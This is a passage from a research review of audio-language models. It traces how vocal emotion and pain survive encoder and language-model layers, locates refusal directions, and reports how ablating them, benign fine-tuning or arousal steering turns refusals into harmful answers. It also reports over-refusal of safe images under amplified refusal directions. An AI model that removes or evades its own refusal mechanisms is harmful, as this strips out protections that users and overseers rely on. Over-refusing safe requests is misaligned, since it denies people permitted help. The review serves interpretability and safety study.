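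### How far acted emotion travels

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B, a spoken-dialogue model. They also probed the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v2 on its own. Their recordings came from Expresso, a dataset that repeats the same sentences in different styles. They used seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. They trained each probe on three of the four speakers and tested it on the fourth.

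The probes' accuracy was about 47 to 55 percent at the first encoder layer and 82 to 85 percent late in the encoder, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. Even Whisper's encoder peaked at 83 percent, although it is trained only to produce the correct text, which is the same whether a sentence is whispered or spoken with a laugh.

The two Qwen models then diverged.

| Where the style is read | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni |
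|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| Projector output | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| First language-model layer | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| Middle language-model layer | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| Last language-model layer | 78.7% | 73.6% |
| The model's own description of the tone | 19.7% | 53.7% |

Each model loses three or four points at the projector. Qwen2-Audio loses nothing further, while Qwen2.5-Omni loses about eight more points across its language model. Koduru and colleagues also tried a probe with a hidden layer, in case the style had moved into a form that a linear probe can't read. This probe did about a point worse on average than the linear one.

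For the last row, the researchers asked each model to describe the tone in its own words, then sorted the descriptions by keyword. This scoring accounts for part of the gap. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni called a sad reading of a weather forecast "sleepy", which counted as an error even though the word suits slow, low-energy speech. But scoring can't explain Qwen2-Audio's results. It recognised 1.2 percent of the whispered clips, against 93.9 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni, even though its internal activations separated the styles about as well as Qwen2.5-Omni's did.

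To find out what the descriptions did depend on, Koduru and colleagues calculated a leakage ratio:

leakage = I(tone; words) / [I(tone; words) + I(tone; style)]

I is normalised mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The ratio is near 1 when the description follows the words and near 0 when it follows the delivery. For Qwen2-Audio, the two terms were 0.2335 and 0.0056, which gives a ratio of 0.977. The ratio was 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.844 for Chroma.

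These figures overstate the role of words, because the dataset has hundreds of sentences and only seven styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratios fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.318 for Chroma. Chroma's classification changes, but the contrast between the Qwen models holds. Koduru and colleagues attribute that contrast to Qwen2.5-Omni's additional training in producing speech, which rewards a model for keeping track of how things sound. That is plausible, though the two models also have different projectors and language models.

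Chroma seems to be a clearer case of loss. Probe accuracy fell from 85 percent in its encoder to 57 percent at the start of a later component, recovered to 80 percent twelve layers on, and ended at 60 percent. The researchers didn't probe the 36-layer language model in between because centered kernel alignment, a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1, was close to 1 for every pair of styles in it. In Whisper, though, the index stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 while a probe told the styles apart with 83 percent accuracy, so a high index doesn't show that style had disappeared from Chroma's language model.

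Peng and Nuchged found a similar pattern for emotion. At the projector output of Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, probes distinguished four emotions with 69 to 72 percent accuracy on VESUS, a set of neutral phrases read by ten actors. All three models have Whisper-type encoders. Phi-4-multimodal, which has a different kind of encoder, was the exception. On CREMA-D, probe accuracy peaked at 84 percent in the middle of its encoder and dropped to 54 percent at the projector, slightly below the accuracy for an untrained copy of the model. Some information about emotion still reached the language model, where a linear probe at layer 29 could recover 0.93 of the 2 bits needed to distinguish four emotions.

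Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, reported a much steeper decline inside the language model. Their probes for age, gender and emotion did well in layers 0 to 6 of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, dropped at layer 7, and approached chance by the end. A probe for what the speaker wanted, such as switching a light on or off, became far more accurate at the same layer. The researchers concluded that the models shift there from mainly representing the voice to mainly representing meaning.

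This conflicts with the 73.6 percent in the table for the last layer of the same Qwen model. Dataset size may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues had 100 clips for each attribute, whereas Koduru and colleagues had enough to form about 1,500 matched pairs for each pairing of styles. The activations have thousands of dimensions, and a probe trained on only a few hundred examples can miss a direction, especially once differences in meaning dominate the vectors. Information about the voice probably remains after layer 7 but becomes less prominent than meaning.

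Another test by Yang and colleagues shows that these layers treat words and voices differently. When a synthetic speaker began a question by claiming to be six or thirty years old, the activations for the two ages moved apart at layer 7. The activations instead became more alike from layer 7 to layer 14 when a child's voice and an adult's voice asked the same question without stating an age.

### Why pain fades earlier

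Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, studied recordings of people with a hand in near-freezing water, along with a warm-water comparison. The 51 speakers read sentences unrelated to pain and also rated their pain aloud. On the unrelated sentences, probes for Qwen2.5-Omni were most accurate in the first encoder block, at 74.1 percent on speakers not used in training (chance is 50). Accuracy then declined through the rest of the encoder and the language model. On the spoken ratings, where the words contain the answer, accuracy rose to almost 100 percent within the encoder and stayed there. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern.

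*Heard but Not Heeded* found speaking style easiest to read at around layer 22 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 32-layer encoder. The model can't account for the difference from this result, because both studies probed Qwen2.5-Omni. The type of probe is unlikely to explain it, since a plain linear probe for pain also peaked in the first block. The number of speakers doesn't seem to explain it either, because CREMA-D has 91 actors, and Peng and Nuchged found the actors' emotions easiest to read at the very end of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder.

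The remaining possible explanations are the cue itself and the way people produced it. The pain was real and often faint. A conventional classifier given 88 acoustic measurements of each clip reached only 65.7 percent. The labels are also noisy, because people rated their own pain and the researchers counted 3 out of 10 as no pain and 4 as pain. But noisy labels should lower accuracy at every layer, so they don't explain why it falls with depth.

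A better explanation is that pain depends on simple acoustic properties that the encoder gradually drops. Li and colleagues found that pain went with changes in loudness, pitch and the balance of frequencies. They could reconstruct most of these properties well from early encoder layers and less well from later ones, but changes in voice quality were hard to recover from any layer. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, similarly found that in Audio Flamingo 3, comparisons of pitch, volume and speed were easier to read from early or middle encoder layers than from the last one. An actor playing anger changes many properties at once, so later layers may still represent the anger even as they lose the exact loudness.

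This explanation remains a guess because the two kinds of recording differ both in the cue and in whether it is sincere. A direct test would record the same people acting an emotion and feeling it. The question matters for refusal because Feng and colleagues modelled their synthetic voices on actors, so the fear in those clips probably passes through a model as acted emotion does. A caller's real fear might not get as far through the model.

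Simple acoustic properties also fade in a model without an encoder. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed the base version of Gemma 4 12B, which projects 40-millisecond pieces of the waveform straight into its 48-layer language model. They gave it 4,620 recordings of sentences read aloud from the TIMIT speech collection, with no text prompt.

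Right after the projection, a probe explained none of the variation in pitch (R² = −0.02, where 1 is a perfect prediction). It explained 93 percent by layer 4 and 24 percent by the last layer. For loudness, the figure peaked at 94 percent in layer 5 and ended at 3 percent, but the model evens out the volume beforehand, which may have affected this result. Individual speech sounds were clearest at layer 11. Speaker identity was almost perfectly readable at layer 6 and nearly unreadable by layer 24, whereas gender stayed within 5 percent of its peak until layer 33. Dialect was only weakly readable at every layer.

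These results show that a language model can build up information about pitch and loudness, which both help convey arousal, by itself and then lose much of it. They don't show how information about emotion moves through Gemma, because TIMIT labels speaker, gender and dialect but not emotion. If panic affects refusal in a model like this, the effect probably has to begin in the early layers, before loudness becomes so hard to decode.

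### When the words and the voice disagree

Even when a vocal cue reaches the language model, the model may rely more on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, introduces LISTEN, a benchmark that separates the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. Six models relied mainly on the words, and they tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral or absent. A harmful request in a panicked voice often has neutral wording, with all the emotion in the delivery.

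Pang and colleagues' VoxParadox is a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about speakers' age, emotion, pitch and similar attributes. In each clip, the speaker claims an attribute that contradicts how they sound. For example, a speaker who sounds sad might claim to be happy, and the question asks how the speaker feels. The researchers used only clips that a speech recogniser transcribed exactly, and for emotion they kept only those in which a separate classifier also detected the intended tone.

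Across 12 models, the average accuracy was 15.3 percent, and the models chose the attribute claimed in the words 64.3 percent of the time. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would have been more accurate. On emotion alone, scores ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4o Audio and 3 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni to 79 percent for Kimi-Audio.

Playing the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the pitch, volume and much of the tone, raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 17.4 to 38.8 percent. The model also chose the falsely claimed attribute less than half as often. Probes of every second layer were also much more accurate than the model's own answers, though their accuracy often dropped where the encoder's output enters the language model. The words never name the true attribute, so a probe could use them to rule out one option, but this small advantage is unlikely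 to explain such a consistent gap.

If the words keep a model from using the emotion in a voice, reducing their influence should help it use that emotion again. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested this in Qwen2-Audio by pairing emotional recordings with written text that made a false claim about the emotion. At first the model repeated the false emotion every time. When the researchers stopped each newly generated token from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21, the model repeated the false emotion in 37.5 percent of its descriptions and named the true one in 50 percent. Blocking attention to the claim in the late layers instead made no difference.

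The experiment covered only about two dozen descriptions, so the percentages are rough. But the model went from never naming the right emotion to naming it half the time, which it couldn't do unless the emotion was available to it. Strengthening the voice was far less effective. When Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the audio vectors by five, the model still followed the text, and its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 100 to 10 percent. Written instructions also have limits. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) found that models favour text over conflicting audio even when explicitly told to trust the audio, although that study tested conflicts between words, not emotions.

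### Intervening on the emotion itself

Peng and Nuchged wanted to know how much of the available emotion a model uses, so they needed a scale for its answers. They tested each model with a transcript alone, with a transcript plus a note such as "(with anger)", and with the recording. They then calculated

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

where each term is the average share of clips of each emotion that the model labelled correctly. Audio Flamingo 3, for example, scored 20.7 percent with transcripts from one English dataset, 99.1 percent with the note added and 68.0 percent with the recordings. Its recovery was therefore 47.3 / 78.4, or 60 percent. On VESUS, recovery ranged from 16 percent in Phi-4-multimodal to 59 percent in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

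They also used the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. This technique applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's vector to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset, the right category was readable this way, but the model used it only partly in its answers. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio, a linear probe could separate questions from statements perfectly, yet the model labelled every recording a statement.

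For the causal test, the researchers went to the layer where the category was easiest to read and added a vector at the answer position only:

x′ = x + α (mean for angry clips − mean for neutral clips)

Without the added vector, Qwen2.5-Omni's output favoured "angry" for 36.6 percent of angry CREMA-D clips. This rose to 75.9 percent with α = 1 and to 100 percent with α = 2, where the added vector was more than a third as long as a typical activation. The answers moved in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. But large values of α also led models to mislabel some clips from the opposite class, so the vector pushes every answer toward one emotion and doesn't make the model better at telling emotions apart.

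The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the vector at that position with one from a matched clip expressing the opposite emotion. This avoids artificial vectors, and it shifted answers in both directions, as predicted.

These results are weaker evidence than they might seem that the model uses vocal emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Peng and Nuchged intervened at layer 26 of 28, which they chose because the emotion could already be decoded there with the model's output step. Moving an activation toward "angry" so close to the output almost certainly makes the word "angry" more likely. The experiments show that a late signal controls the answer to a question about emotion, but not whether the same signal would influence a different decision, such as whether to refuse.

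To analyze the signal in more detail, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Adjusting between 33 and 102 features, out of at least 24,576, was enough to produce the desired emotion in 17 of the 18 combinations. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, some of the most influential features correlated with the energy of the voice (0.51 to 0.73 on CREMA-D). Some of what a probe identifies as anger may therefore be arousal, which anger shares with panic and delight.

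Pain is a useful comparison because some models perceive its acoustic signs but don't infer pain from them. Li and colleagues gave models pairs of clips with exaggerated differences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the higher-pitched clip every time. When asked which clip was spoken in pain, it was right 52.4 percent of the time, about chance. Adding the acoustic measurements to the prompt as text raised this to 82.2 percent, and giving it the measurements alone raised it to 89.4 percent. The model could infer pain from written measurements of pitch and loudness, but it didn't do so from the audio.

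### Training models to use the voice

If information about vocal style already reaches the language model, improving the components before it should help only a little. Koduru and colleagues retrained only the projector of Qwen2-Audio, rewarding it for making style easier to read from its output and words harder to read. The leakage ratio rose only from 0.977 to 0.979. They concluded that style and words overlap in the encoder's output in a way a linear projector can't separate. A simpler explanation is that the projector wasn't the problem, because style was already readable at its output and throughout the language model.

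Training the language model works better. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on questions about voices, with and without a module that mixes in the outputs of earlier encoder layers. The mixture depends on the question. The table shows accuracy on the emotion questions in VoxParadox, which the researchers kept out of training.

| Version | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% | 24.5% |
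| Fine-tuned without the mixing module | 61.0% | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the mixing module | 78.5% | 55.5% |

Most of Qwen2-Audio's improvement came without access to the earlier layers, so the encoder's normal output already contained much of the information the model needed. Audio Flamingo 3 gained more from the earlier layers, which suggests that it had both lost some information and failed to use what remained.

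Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only layers 0 to 14 of the language model, using pairs of clips with the same words and different voices. During training, they attached a small classifier to help the model represent the speaker's attributes. This method worked better than fine-tuning every layer. It also made the models more careful when children asked about tasks that are reasonable for an adult, such as repairing a lamp. The words in those questions don't reveal the speaker's age, so the added caution must have come from the voice.

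### Lost information or unused information

For acted emotion, models fail to use more information than they lose. Emotion becomes easier for probes to read through most of the encoder, then weakens somewhat at the projector and, in some models, again inside the language model. Those losses are modest compared with the gap between what probes can read and what appears in the models' answers, and fine-tuning the language model closes much of that gap. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues came to a similar view from the behaviour of newer systems. Safeguards often weakened when the relevant cue was in the voice or the surroundings, usually not because the systems failed to detect it. Phi-4-multimodal is an exception to this pattern for emotion, and information about pain is also lost.

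The probes in these studies mostly read the audio positions, and when they read the position where the answer begins, the prompt had asked about the speaker's tone. Without that question, as in a harmful request, the model may never carry the emotion to the end of the prompt, and these studies didn't test whether it does. In Qwen2.5-Omni, style was still readable at the audio positions with 78 percent accuracy at layer 13, and Foo and Lee found a strong effect on refusal at layer 16 of the same model. The emotion is therefore present at about the right depth, and it could affect refusal if attention brings it to the positions where the model chooses its first word.

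## Locating the refusal direction in audio-language models

The language model inside an audio-language model has usually already had safety training on text. When the combined model refuses a harmful spoken request, the refusal signal might already be present in the projector's output vectors, or it might form inside the language model. Foo and Lee tested this in five models by removing a refusal direction at one site at a time and measuring how far the first-token refusal margin G fell. G always fell most when they removed the direction in the middle and later layers of the language model. Removing a similar direction where the audio enters had little effect.

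### One direction, one site at a time

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories of harm from AdvBench and two similar collections. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. They converted all the requests to speech using the same synthetic voice.

At each language-model layer they tested, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless clips at the last position of the prompt. The projector outputs only audio vectors, so it has no such position. For the projector, they averaged the vectors within each clip and compared those averages.

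Foo and Lee fitted their directions on ten categories and tested them on the other four (drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), because a direction can look more powerful than it is when tested on the prompts that produced it. They removed each layer's direction only at that layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues had removed a single direction at every layer. Foo and Lee's intervention is weaker, but it shows how much G depends on each layer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni.

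| What the researchers removed | Change in G on harmful clips |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| Sixteen dimensions at the projector | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |
| The encoder's entire output | −4.7 |

Random directions changed G by at most 0.02. The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26 of 28, so no single layer is responsible. When the researchers instead held out one category at a time, they got −7.53 at layer 16 and −0.005 at the projector.

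Removing the layer 16 direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, leaving refusal and compliance openers roughly level. To reverse this, Foo and Lee recorded each prompt's projection on the direction at the last position, removed the direction, and added the recorded amount back at every position. This recovered 95 percent of the lost margin, while restoring a random coordinate recovered none of it. The restored amount was correct only at the last position, so the exact values at earlier positions seem to matter little. Adding the direction to harmless clips raised their margin by 7.24.

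### Why the projector still matters

In Qwen2.5-Omni, a spoken request can reach the language model only through the projector. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros on 16 clips, G fell by 4.7, because the model no longer had a request to refuse. The remaining tendency toward refusal may have little to do with harm, since a model that receives no speech might also begin its reply with "I" to explain that it can't hear a question.

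The information that leads to refusal therefore passes through the projector, but it doesn't lie mainly along the direction the researchers removed there. A likely reason is that the harm in a request depends on how its words combine. "How can I get into a house without the neighbours noticing?" and "How can neighbours notice someone getting into a house?" use nearly the same words, so the two would look much alike when averaged over a whole clip. The language model has to use attention to relate the words to one another before its activations can separate the harmful request from the harmless one.

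Foo and Lee also removed the original direction together with the 15 other dimensions along which the harmful clips varied most. This still produced only 2 percent of the layer 16 effect. But the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the relevant information could be spread over many of them or lie along different ones at different moments in the clip. A test inside the encoder was even less informative, because only 2 to 3 percent of the component they removed survived the encoder's final processing steps.

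Foo and Lee found the same contrast between the audio interface and the language model in the other models for which they reported interface results. Removing the direction at the interface changed G by −0.004 in Voxtral Mini and −0.07 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In Ultravox, it raised G by 0.40, a small shift toward refusal.

### Directions fitted on text

If the refusal mechanism comes from the language model's text training, a direction fitted on written requests should also work on spoken ones. Foo and Lee gave the same requests to Qwen2.5-Omni's language model as text and fitted a second direction at layer 16. Removing this text-fitted direction on spoken requests had 99 percent of the effect of removing the audio-fitted one. Removing the audio-fitted direction on written requests had 73 percent of the effect of removing the text-fitted one.

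The text-fitted and audio-fitted directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, so they overlap only partly. If the harmful part of an activation lay entirely along the audio-fitted direction, removing the text-fitted one would take away only 58 percent of it (0.76 squared). Since the actual effect was 99 percent, G probably depends mostly on what the two directions share.

This could happen if the model forms something like an internal transcript and then treats the request as it would treat text. Such a transcript would preserve the request but might leave out panic in the speaker's voice. Foo and Lee checked whether the transfer depended on identical wording by fitting the direction on 541 pairs and testing it on 47 paraphrased requests. The effect was 75 percent as large as with the original wording. The exact words therefore aren't essential, but the model could transcribe a paraphrase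 just as well, so an internal transcript remains possible.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio in *SARSteer* and concluded that speech activations can't serve as a basis for safety steering. This conflicts with the transfer that Foo and Lee measured.

Refusal directions fitted on text also work on images, but they can cause over-refusal, which may also happen with sound. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) amplified these directions in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 while the models captioned images. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, but at layer 10 of Gemma 3 the model refused 96.4 percent of safe images.

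The cause was that safe and unsafe images both had a large projection on Gemma 3's refusal direction, apparently just because they were images. The researchers estimated this shared offset from randomly coloured images with no content. After they subtracted it, safe and unsafe images separated much better along the direction. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) similarly found that non-text inputs shift a model's activations and reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along a text-aligned refusal direction. Attacks succeeded more often when the shift was larger, and counteracting the shift restored much of the separation.

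*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) also reports a refusal direction shared by several types of input, along with a refusal vector that shrinks in the middle layers. A direction can therefore transfer well from text while the typical projection onto it still depends on the type of input. Foo and Lee's transfer percentages measure the effect of removing the direction, so one can't tell from them whether speech itself raises or lowers the projection.

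### Easy to decode at layer 8, but little used there

Harmful and harmless clips are easy to tell apart well before G depends on the difference. At every language-model layer where Foo and Lee intervened in Qwen2.5-Omni, including layer 8, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.997. This area is the probability that a random harmful clip has a larger projection than a random harmless one.

Removing the direction at layer 8 might have little lasting effect, because attention in later layers can bring more information about the request from the audio positions to the last position. To test whether later layers make up for the removal, Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together. This changed G by −6.01, or 85 percent of the layer 16 effect in the same run. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the result doesn't show that the earlier layers contributed much. Removing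 the directions at layers 8 to 13 together would be a clearer test.

In text models too, a layer can separate harmful from harmless prompts well and still be a poor place to control refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared layers in a Llama 3 model using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Harmful and harmless prompts were further apart at layer 7 (d = 2.49) than at layer 10, but layer 10 was the best place to intervene. At layer 7, no intervention strength could both suppress and induce refusals.

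Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, trained probes on six audio-language models under jailbreaks to distinguish harmful clips that had drawn unsafe answers from harmless clips that had drawn safe ones. The probes became more accurate in the middle and later layers, while the estimated probability of refusal words stayed near zero throughout. They call this the risk-to-refusal gap and conclude that the models represent the risk internally but do not refuse.

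That is plausible, but the probes may have used other cues. The harmful clips came from jailbreak collections that include altered audio and conversations between several speakers, whereas the harmless ones were ordinary synthetic speech, so a probe could separate many of them by format. The refusal probability is low partly because the researchers chose harmful clips that the model had failed to refuse. The finding fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal in text models, but harmful and harmless clips altered in the same ways would provide stronger evidence.

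### Harmful content or the way a request is phrased

Foo and Lee's harmful requests are mostly natural commands, while the harmless ones come from a fixed set of templates, so the direction may partly encode this difference in form. When they refitted the direction using naturally written harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the layer 16 effect shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. This was still far larger than the layer 8 effect of −0.03.

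The smaller figure may understate the effect of harmful content. XSTest's safe prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones, so some of them may also raise the refusal signal. Subtracting their average would then remove part of the signal the researchers wanted to measure.

As another control, Foo and Lee fitted directions between two groups of harmless prompts, which differ in wording but not in harm. Over eight such splits, removing the direction moved G by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. The largest shift is slightly bigger than the one from the refitted direction, which gives more reason for caution. But the average is much smaller, so the refitted direction probably captures more than ordinary differences in wording. In two other synthetic voices, the intervention also lowered G on XSTest's safe prompts by about 2.9, compared with 6.8 and 7.6 for the unsafe ones.

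The researchers therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harmfulness. In a study of emotion, a fall in the projection onto this direction would be evidence of a weaker tendency to refuse, but it wouldn't show that the model represented the request as less harmful.

### From the margin to the written answer

Similar drops in G had very different effects on the models' answers. The table gives each model's refusal rate on harmful requests, its normal margin, the change after removing one direction at the listed layer, and the share of refusals that became harmful answers.

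| Model | Refusal rate | Normal G | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (layer 20) | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0% |

The normal margin explains part of this. Subtracting the change from Ultravox's normal margin leaves about 5.4, so refusal openers would still be more than 200 times as probable as compliance openers. DeSTA2.5-Audio would keep a margin of about 2.2, or odds of roughly 9 to 1. These are estimates, because the normal margins and the changes come from separate runs. The margins also don't explain why Voxtral Mini, whose margin would fall below zero, gave harmful answers less often than Qwen2.5-Omni.

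Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral Mini also failed Foo and Lee's safety requirement, which was to refuse at least 70 percent of harmful requests and answer at least 80 percent of harmless ones. In Audio Flamingo 3, they fitted and tested the direction on the same 41 refused prompts, so the size of the direction's effect isn't comparable with its size in the other models. They left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing to begin with.

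### How training changes the refusal signal

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three audio-language models on harmless spoken questions while leaving the audio encoders unchanged. They often selected the questions closest to harmful requests in an embedding space, a set of vectors in which similar items lie near each other. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 4.6 to 87.1 percent.

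They looked for the cause in two of the models by running 520 harmful requests through the original versions. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for requests the model had answered from the average for those it had refused, which gave a refusal direction. They measured the projection onto this direction before and after training. The table shows the results at layer 26, near the end of both language models, after training on questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests.

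| Model and training | Average projection | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.7% |
| Trained on a quarter of the spoken questions | 34 | 20.2% |
| Trained on three quarters of the spoken questions | 8 | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.2% |
| Trained on a quarter of the spoken questions | 37 | 9.4% |
| Trained on the same quarter as text | 42 | 16.4% |

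In Audio Flamingo 3, a lower projection onto the refusal direction goes with more harmful answers. Qwen2.5-Omni fits this pattern less well, because training on text left it with a slightly higher projection than training on speech but nearly twice as many harmful answers. Its direction is also unreliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so anything unusual about that request is part of the direction. The signal fell along with refusals in these models, but Roh and colleagues didn't remove or restore the direction, so their results don't establish that the weaker signal caused the harmful answers.

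They also argue that the trained models still recognise harm and have only stopped refusing. The unchanged encoders are weak evidence for this, since Foo and Lee found that refusal depends mainly on the language model, which the training did alter. Better evidence is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 30.1 to 0.6 percent in the most vulnerable version of Qwen2.5-Omni. But the test requests were all harmful, so an instruction that made the model refuse everything would have produced the same result.

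Roh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers 23.5 percent of the time after training on the harmless clips that sounded most like the harmful ones, compared with 9.4 percent for the clips with the most similar wording. Training on similar-sounding clips made Audio Flamingo 3 safer. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to the connectors, and they describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing the encoder's output straight to the language model. But Foo and Lee intervened at a projector in Qwen2.5-Omni, and Koduru and colleagues also list one. The harmful clips also all came from one speech synthesiser, so a harmless clip could count as similar-sounding just because it sounded synthetic.

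Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, measured refusal at the very end of the model. They took the last layer's vector at the final position and calculated the logit for "I", the usual first word of a refusal in Qwen's audio models:

logit of "I" = Σ w(p) v(p)

Here v(p) is coordinate p of the vector, and w(p) is the fixed weight that connects it to the word. The researchers used the formula to calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the difference between a refused harmful request and a similar harmless one. They kept the coordinates that contributed most and fine-tuned the models to shift those coordinates in opposite directions for harmful and harmless requests.

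On spoken requests accompanied by a text prompt, harmful answers fell from 56.7 to 7.5 percent in Qwen-Audio, from 28.1 to 5.9 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 10.0 to 2.1 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni. Over-refusal rose by only 0.9 percentage points on average. The method evidently works, but it doesn't locate the source of refusal. Anything that makes a model begin its answer with "I" has to show up in the last layer's vector, whatever happened in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues also chose the coordinates using refusals they had produced by telling the models that the questions violated policy. Earlier work on text models found that such instructed refusals depend on different directions from those that safety training produces.

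### What this means for an emotional voice

Foo and Lee used only synthetic speech and didn't vary its emotion, so their results don't show whether panic affects refusal. The words of a request determine whether Qwen2.5-Omni refuses it, yet removing one direction at the projector barely changed G. A similarly small effect for panic at the projector would therefore be weak evidence that panic doesn't affect refusal. Their results do show that the middle and later layers of the language model are a better place to look, and speaking style is still readable there.

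The text-fitted direction is useful here because written requests have no tone of voice. If a panicked voice changes a request's projection onto that direction, the cause can't be a difference in tone between the harmful and harmless examples used to fit it. Researchers would also need to test harmless requests in the same panicked voice, since panic might shift every projection by the same amount, as images did in Gemma 3.

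A shift could be real and still leave the answers unchanged, especially in Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a large margin. Audio Flamingo 3 has a much smaller margin, so a weaker shift could be enough to change its answers.

Researchers could then use Foo and Lee's recovery procedure to test whether the shift causes the change in behaviour. They would record the projection from the calm version of a request and restore it while the model processes the panicked version. If the refusal returned, panic would have acted at least partly through this direction. If the model still complied, they would have to look at the other refusal directions or at the later layers.

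## Steering along emotional axes and watching refusal

Panic in a recorded voice changes the sound, the encoder's output and every later stage of processing, so a change in refusal could start at any of them. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the model's internal representation of emotion while it processes a harmful request. Sun, Yan and colleagues did this with three text models in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). When the researchers pushed activations toward what they identify as high arousal, the models refused less, and when they pushed the other way, the models refused more. The effect is large in one model, but there are good reasons to doubt that arousal causes it.

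### Building the two axes

Sun and colleagues started with GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept the comments with a single label, ran them through Llama 3.1-8B and saved the activation at the last token in each layer. For each emotion e, they calculated

v(e) = mean activation on comments labelled e − mean activation on neutral comments

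They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1, and averaged its ratings over three versions of the question. Excitement scored 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, fear −0.70 and 0.80, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

The researchers then looked for directions in activation space that reproduce these ratings. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so with only 27 vectors, endless directions would fit perfectly. To narrow the choice, they subtracted the average of the 27 vectors and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let U contain the main directions, Z each emotion's coordinates along them, and y the ratings minus their average. Ridge regression chooses

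β = the b that minimises ‖Zb − y‖² + λ‖b‖²

Here ‖Zb − y‖² measures how far the predictions are from the ratings, and λ‖b‖² penalises large weights, which makes the fit less sensitive to quirks of individual emotions. The axis is w = Uβ, scaled to length 1.

A valence axis and an arousal axis fitted this way may overlap. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting from one axis its component along the other. If the valence axis stays as it is, the arousal axis becomes

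a = w(arousal) − [w(arousal) · w(valence)] w(valence)

again scaled to length 1.

At the best layers, positions along the axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A single principal component reached 0.89 for valence but only 0.54 for arousal. The emotion vectors therefore differ mainly in valence, while arousal is spread over several lesser components. High correlations are easy to get with 27 points and several adjustable weights, so tests on other material are more informative.

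### Refusal rates along the arousal axis

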